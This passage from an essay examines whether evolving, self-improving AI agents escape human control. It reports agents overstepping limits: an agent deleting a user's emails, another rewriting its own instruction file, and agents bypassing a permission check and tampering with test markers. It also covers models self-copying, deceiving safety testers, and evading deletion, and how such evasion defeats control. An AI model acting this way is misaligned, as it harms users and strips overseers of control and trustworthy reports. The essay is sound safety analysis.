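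It is unknown how severe this trade-off is. Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to find out, but do not run them. Researchers could stop an open-ended run halfway, continue it in several copies with different random mutations, and see how far the copies diverge. If the copies all ended up in similar places, it might be possible to steer the process. In another experiment, a search would look for as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a forbidden one, such as driving a robot into a wall.

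Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system keeps producing things that are harder to predict. A safety check at time t relies on what observers know at that time, so it can approve the next product, whose expected harm is below some limit ε, without reliably predicting the harm of a much later one.

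That conclusion is stronger than the definition supports. An ever stranger series of musical pieces, for example, would be unpredictable but harmless. The definition also requires that observers predict better as they see more, so an overseer who keeps studying the system may keep up with it if new products do not arrive too quickly. This makes a trade-off between speed and safety plausible but does not prove it unavoidable.

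Sheth and colleagues give examples from OpenClaw, a popular program for running language-model agents. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the effect for two weeks. The second example shows how a change can persist once an agent can edit its own instructions, though neither agent was part of an evolving population.

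### Following a fault through its descendants

A persistent change matters more when other agents inherit it. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two programming agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score, and passes the skill on to later versions, so deleting the original record would no longer remove the fault.

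They propose measuring safety at four levels: a single version of a system, the change from one version to the next, a whole sequence of changes, and all the descendants of a version. The comparisons need a fixed outside evaluator. If the evaluator changes along with the system, as it does in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a better safety score may only reflect a more lenient evaluator.

One of their measures separates the risk that comes from new variants from the risk that selection adds:

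selection shift = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the measured risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share among the proposals and pₖ is its share after selection. In Gong and colleagues' example, two equally weighted candidates take harmful actions 10 and 30 per cent of the time, so the average risk is 20 per cent. If the evaluator always picks the second, selection raises the risk to 30 per cent, a shift of 10 percentage points. If a system is getting more dangerous but the shift is zero, that would suggest the problem lies in the source of variation, perhaps the language model that writes the edits. Calculating the shift requires keeping the rejected candidates and testing them too.

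The framework also includes an experiment to test whether a fault has spread. Researchers would introduce a harmful influence, let the system evolve, remove the influence and then test what remains. After repairing the system, they would let it evolve again to see whether the fault returned. To prevent faults, Gong and colleagues recommend that agents be unable to edit their own safety tests or permissions, that new versions run in isolation before anyone adopts them, and that whoever approves a change be independent of whatever proposed it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* does not test these controls together on an evolving system. The Darwin Gödel Machine already used some of them. Its agents ran in isolation with time limits, and its archive recorded every change, so researchers could read the edit that removed the markers. However, it did not prevent agents from tampering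 with the markers. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

Shao and colleagues did test several simpler remedies for misevolution.

| Remedy | Measure (%) | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training after the model trains itself | Safe responses | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Telling the agent that memories are only for reference | Harmful coding requests refused | 54.4 | 66.9 |
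| Telling the final workflow step to consider safety | Harmful coding requests refused | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Telling the agent to reject unsafe outside software | Malicious software refused | 7.3 | 69.0 |

The first three left the agents less safe than before they evolved. The fourth helped most, but the agent still accepted almost a third of the malicious software. Shao and colleagues also recommend, but have not tried, scanning every new tool for weaknesses and having a second model check it again before each reuse. Sheth and colleagues' suggestions, also research proposals, include a limit on how much each new product may differ from the last and overseers that evolve alongside the system they watch.

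Ofria's fix remains the clearest success, and it tracked safety along lines of descent, as Gong and colleagues advise. But it dealt with a single number that he could measure directly. For an agent whose faults may lie in its memory, tools and model weights, Gong and colleagues say it is an open problem to tell whether a repair has removed a fault or only stopped it from appearing in the tests.

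## Who controls which systems reproduce

Ofria could delete any organism in Avida, and Zhang and colleagues' software selected which agents became parents. Nobody has that much control over commercial AI. Developers choose which models to build on, customers choose which ones to use, and anyone can copy and change a model whose weights are public. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI under these conditions and favour selfish systems. He called a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

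### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks's argument has six steps.

1. AI systems vary. Many companies and armies will run agents with different goals and different rules.
2. New systems resemble old ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate what worked.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. Competition will stop people from choosing carefully what spreads. A company that checks all its agents' decisions will lose business to one that stopped checking after a year without problems.
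5. Selection of this kind usually favours selfish traits. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. An agent that is awkward to switch off stays in use longer.
6. The conditions that let altruism evolve will not hold between AI systems and people.

The last step follows from the rules for cooperation. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness is close to zero between a person and an AI agent but 1 between two copies of the same agent, so kin selection would lead the copies to favour each other. Tit for tat needs w > c/b, where w is the probability of meeting again, c is the cost of helping and b is the value of the returned favour. Since w cannot exceed 1, the condition fails when b is less than c. That would be the case for an AI helping people if it could do everything they offer with fewer resources than helping them would take.

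The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, and AI development clearly meets them. As evidence for the fourth, Hendrycks notes that developers switched from programs with readable rules to neural networks that nobody fully understands, because the networks worked better.

### The case for domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that selection acts on AI, but deny that it must favour selfishness. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. They also hold when breeders kill every dog that bites, which produces gentle dogs. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only when selection is blind.

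Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI systems qualify easily, because people decide which ones to develop and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Boudry and Friederich also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and take ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier models.

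A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich add that an AI able to redesign itself would probably plan its own evolution. Its successors might then escape the effects of blind selection, but people would no longer control which systems reproduce.

### Tame foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, in what became the best-known test of what a breeder can do. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His team did not train the foxes. They tested how the young foxes reacted when a person tried to feed and touch them, and typically bred from no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females.

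Lyudmila Trut, who continued the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported the results in 1999. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the cubs were in the tamest class. These cubs whimpered for attention and licked people, as dogs do. The share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and to between 70 and 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. The team also bred a line for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer.

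In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the usual account of the experiment by tracing the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. The animals were not wild when Belyaev began, so the experiment does not show that a wild species can be tamed in 30 generations. Some foxes on the Canadian farms already had white patches, which many writers had treated as a side effect of selecting for tameness. The main result still holds, because the tame and aggressive lines came from similar farm stock and now behave in opposite ways.

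The foxes were an easy case in other respects. Belyaev's team selected directly for the trait it wanted and could measure it by putting a hand in the cage. The foxes could not breed unless the staff let them, and nobody was trying to make them cleverer. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that cubs from the tame line followed a pointing finger to hidden food better than ordinary farm foxes did. Selection for tameness had changed another trait too, in this case in a way that people would welcome.

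### When the breeder wants intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who described the breeder and ecosystem scenarios in April 2026, think AI could change in a much less welcome way. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires copying as well as Lewontin's three conditions. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* in The Brighter Side of News, they expect these systems to evolve faster than living things, because an agent can pass on what it has learnt, combine its weights with another model's and borrow useful code.

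Boudry and Friederich use the same kind of borrowing as evidence that AI evolution is less Darwinian. Such evolution may still be dangerous. Bacteria, for example, pass genes for antibiotic resistance between lineages. Borrowing does change what selection acts on, because a skill that many agents copy may spread even if no particular agent does. Inspecting agents one at a time could therefore miss the skill that is evolving.

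Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to the comparison with domestication mainly because of the trait under selection. Breeders wanted more milk or bigger fruit, which do not help an organism escape. Developers want greater cognitive ability, which the researchers fear will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs are far stronger than any human player but no harder to control than they were decades ago. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about how hard it is to control agents that write software and spend money.

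The dispute depends on how ability and controllability are correlated. Suppose a developer makes a large number of variants and keeps the most capable tenth. If ability follows a bell curve, the chosen variants average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If ability and controllability have a correlation of −0.2, the chosen variants also average 0.35 standard deviations less controllable. Ten such rounds, with full inheritance and fresh variation each time, would lower controllability by 3.5 standard deviations, leaving the average variant less controllable than 99.9 per cent of the original ones. If the correlation were zero, selection would not change average controllability.

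A developer can prevent this decline quite easily by ranking variants on ability plus one fifth of controllability, both in standard deviations. Controllability then stays level, and ability rises only 2 per cent more slowly. This supports Boudry, but the method requires an accurate measure of controllability. Neither side offers one, or an estimate of the correlation between ability and controllability.

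Müller and colleagues doubt that developers will have such a measure. They argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which limits the chance of finding rare but catastrophic failures. Statistics supports this argument, since after an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tests without a failure, and a popular agent could perform that many tasks in a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the tests as in them, and Avida's organisms did not.

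Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that AI may become opaque, but points out that breeders chose dogs by their looks and behavior for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine* mentions a less reassuring example, potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. A company can put a faulty model into millions of conversations in a day, whereas a bad potato variety has to be planted and harvested before it can hurt many people.

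### Many breeders or an ecology

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's criticism and a reply from Müller and colleagues. They disagreed partly over whether AI has breeders at all. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected in their April paper, also in *PNAS*, that the comparison with domestication presumes central control. Hobbyists, companies and criminals can all copy and modify public models, which the three researchers said looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

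Boudry replies that domestication seldom had central control either. Countless people produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without meaning to. Their tastes differed, so dogs evolved in many directions. Similarly, he expects a variety of breeders to make it less likely that all AI will evolve the same dangerous trait.

That argument works for traits the breeders disagree about. One user may want a chatty agent and another a terse one, and those preferences cancel out. But if nearly everyone prefers an agent that finishes a job without stopping to ask permission, that preference adds up across millions of users, even though none of them set out to breed agents that ask less. Darwin called a similar process in farming unconscious selection. Like much of the market for AI, it falls between deliberate breeding and blind selection.

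### Does the market select blindly?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selection continues after a company has released a docile model. Social media platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention, criminals may favour those that attack well, and investors may reward whoever releases a product first. Boudry accepts that this could do harm but does not count it as blind selection, because people still choose the traits they want. Similarly, tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive for profit, and calling the cigarettes selfish would not help explain this.

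Which traits the market rewards matters more for control than what the selection process is called. Boudry and Friederich show that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am went bankrupt after one of its aircraft was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988, partly because of legal settlements over its security failures. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to lower its safety standards.

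Customers, regulators and courts could produce those results because crashes and meltdowns are hard to miss. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI may be harder to regulate because it has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it might fail, and because it is hard to see how it works. A third reason is that the harm may fall on someone other than the customer. A passenger who fears a crash can choose another airline, but someone whose computer is attacked by an AI agent never chose that agent. Market competition does not discourage such harm unless the law makes someone pay for it.

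Hendrycks's fourth step remains unproved, because competition in these examples sometimes reduces safety and sometimes improves it. Careless customers alone are not enough to support his fifth step, because an agent that helps its user cheat others becomes more useful to that user but not necessarily harder to switch off.

### Is deception evolved?

In the April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders cannot tell which systems are safe. As evidence, they cite language models that behave deceptively and hidden triggers that survive safety training. Boudry thinks the models are mostly continuing a story. They learnt from human writing, which contains many liars, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI produces what a rogue AI would say. Deception could have evolved only if deceptive systems had outcompeted honest ones over many generations. He believes selection works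 against deception, because companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people.

Boudry adds that a real deceiver has something to gain. A moth whose wings look like an owl's eyes understands nothing, but its genes become more common if birds stay away. He sees no such feedback for a language model, because once it is in use, fooling people does not affect its future copies.

He is probably right about where the behaviour came from, since nobody has shown generations of honest models losing to deceptive ones. The claim that a model has nothing to gain by deceiving is weaker. Companies release models that pass safety tests and build new ones from them, so a model that passes by misleading its testers leaves more descendants. Retraining removes only the deception that somebody notices, so if a company catches clumsy deception more often than subtle deception, its tests favour the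 subtle kind.

Boudry and Friederich object that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. This is a fair reply to some stories about scheming AI, but it does not apply to Avida's organisms, which got past Ofria's test without having any intentions to hide. Those organisms were replicators from the start, however, while today's models depend on people to copy them. Müller and colleagues write that deception, whether or not it evolved, gives agents leverage over people, which could help the agents gain the ability to copy themselves.

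### Copies that nobody approved

AI models have already copied themselves in tests, in some cases without explicit instructions. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not cause this, but think such copying could allow the ecosystem scenario to begin. The April paper was more cautious, judging that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that AI systems still depended on people to maintain them, according to The Brighter Side of News.

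Sustained evolution would require a good deal more than copying:

- Copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and a perfect copy gives selection nothing to choose between. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools could supply the variation.
- Some of those differences would have to affect how well the copies spread. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* includes this among its conditions for computers to evolve without people. They would have to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it.
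- Copies would need computing power and electricity for as long as they ran, and the machines they ran on would need repair.
- Each copy would have to leave more than one surviving copy, on average, before somebody deleted it.

Even then, evolution might soon stall. According to *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018), researchers increasingly agree that variation, heredity and selection are enough only for a limited kind of evolution, and Tierra's parasites illustrate how far that kind can go. But a lineage would not have to evolve far to do damage. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself. *Robot Evolution* similarly warns that physical robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially if they worked together as ants do.

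In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of spreading between animals in the wild, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that people knew before 2020 how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes better. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

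### The record of computer viruses

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. A new virus may spread quickly, but defenders adapt long before it has infected every computer, and after decades neither side has won a lasting victory. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones, and thinks humans could be permanently defeated only if an AI improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

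Boudry's own earlier paper with Friederich, *The Selfish Machine*, weakens the comparison because it lists most computer viruses as replicators without variation. Such a virus stays the same until a programmer changes it, so decades of successful defence are weak evidence about replicators that can adapt by themselves. Boudry notes that some viruses do alter their own code, but they mostly change their appearance by rules a programmer wrote and do not invent new ways to spread.

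The comparison with parasites is partly apt, because feral AI would need electricity and hardware that people maintain. A lineage that destroyed this supply would die out, but natural selection does not act on future consequences, so a harmful variant could still spread before then. The Brighter Side of News recounts another case from the April paper, in which photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. Unlike parasites, these bacteria did not depend on the organisms they harmed, so the loss of those organisms did not limit their spread.

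### Removal favours what it misses

When penicillin became available in the mid-1940s, it easily cured most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections, according to the National Academies. Most strains now resist it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect evolving AI to become resistant to attempts to control it in the same way. They argue that unless control is perfect, it will select most strongly for the ability to evade control.

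Suppose 10,000 unauthorised copies of an agent are running. In each round, defenders find and delete 90 per cent of the common variant but only 50 per cent of a rare one. Each survivor then makes three more copies of itself. The number of common copies is therefore multiplied by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 each round, and the number of rare copies by 0.5 × 4 = 2.

| Round | Common variant | Rare variant | Total | Share of rare variant (%) |
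|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 3,960 | 200 | 4,160 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,584 | 400 | 1,984 | 20 |
| 3 | 634 | 800 | 1,434 | 56 |
| 4 | 253 | 1,600 | 1,853 | 86 |
| 5 | 101 | 3,200 | 3,301 | 97 |
| 6 | 41 | 6,400 | 6,441 | 99 |
| 7 | 16 | 12,800 | 12,816 | 99.9 |

The number of copies falls by 86 per cent over the first three rounds, so the defenders seem to be winning. By the seventh round there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all of them are hard to catch. The same arithmetic can apply when a company discards models that fail a safety test. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working, but scores would also improve if the tests removed only the obvious failures.

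By the same calculation, control does not have to be perfect. If each survivor becomes g copies, a variant dies out when defenders catch more than 1 − 1/g of it. With g = 4, that is 75 per cent. Catching 80 per cent of each variant would eliminate both, although any difference would still favour the one that was harder to catch. People eradicated smallpox without preventing every infection. The danger is that a variant caught too rarely to die out already exists or appears before the others are gone. More copies and more time make this more likely.

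Defenders can also combine methods. For genetically engineered organisms, the US National Academies recommend using two or more safety measures with different weaknesses. If a second, independent method caught 90 per cent of the rare variant, only 5 per cent would survive each round, and its numbers would fall by a factor of five each time. A variant would then have to evade both methods to spread. Combining methods protects much less if one change defeats both, which might happen if they relied on the same monitoring software.

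### Controlling who can copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI reproduction to stay under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". Their proposals include human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, licences for developers and the release of new systems in stages. A company can apply such rules in its own data centres, but no authority can recall copies of models whose weights are already public. A single authority would also apply its mistakes everywhere and remove the variety of breeders that Boudry considers a safeguard.

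Müller and colleagues justify early action with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that precaution has also done harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and for the suspension of a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He accepts that truly catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment.

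The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests, because Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would prevent little useful work, since few useful jobs require an agent to copy itself without permission. Restricting all public models would disrupt much more, because researchers and small companies depend on them, so it requires stronger evidence.

A second group of proposals would limit what agents can pass on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest treating variants as genetic material and checking the origin of merged models and of adapters (small sets of weights that modify a larger model). Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that also cover instructions, memories and tools. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

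Such records reveal a harmful edit only after an agent has made it. Reviewing every inherited change in advance would be difficult when an agent saves a note after each task. A more practical rule might let an agent keep its notes but require approval before other agents can inherit them. Neither rule would constrain criminals or feral lineages that nobody is recording.

Rana and Singh also want regulators to assess how evolvable a whole system is, including the software around the model. They list five properties: creating new instances, keeping heritable changes, producing variation, facing selection, and having access to an outside environment such as the internet. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly had heritable changes, variation and selection, but a separate program controlled the copying, and the agents ran in isolation. A commercial assistant with a memory and a web browser could also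 have most of the five. The list can therefore help regulators decide which systems need a closer look, but it does not specify how much of each property is too much. Some of the limits that Rana and Singh propose are simple prohibitions, such as barring agents from acquiring cloud computing themselves and banning unsupervised deployment.

Genetic engineering already has a numerical limit for escaped cells. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* cites a US National Institutes of Health guideline under which fewer than one escaped cell in 10⁸ is acceptably safe. The paper warns that this limit may not be strict enough as people use engineered organisms on a larger scale. A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about 10¹² cells, so about 10,000 could escape even at the permitted rate.

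A natural equivalent for AI would be epidemiologists' reproduction number, R, here the average number of unauthorised copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If R stays below 1, a single copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself, which is two at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. At R = 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone would average about 117 copies, and the number would keep growing. Each additional copy could change in a way that pushes R above 1, so a safe limit would have to be well below 1. Developers would have to estimate R in isolated tests, where an agent may not behave as it would outside, and repeat the estimate whenever the agent changed.
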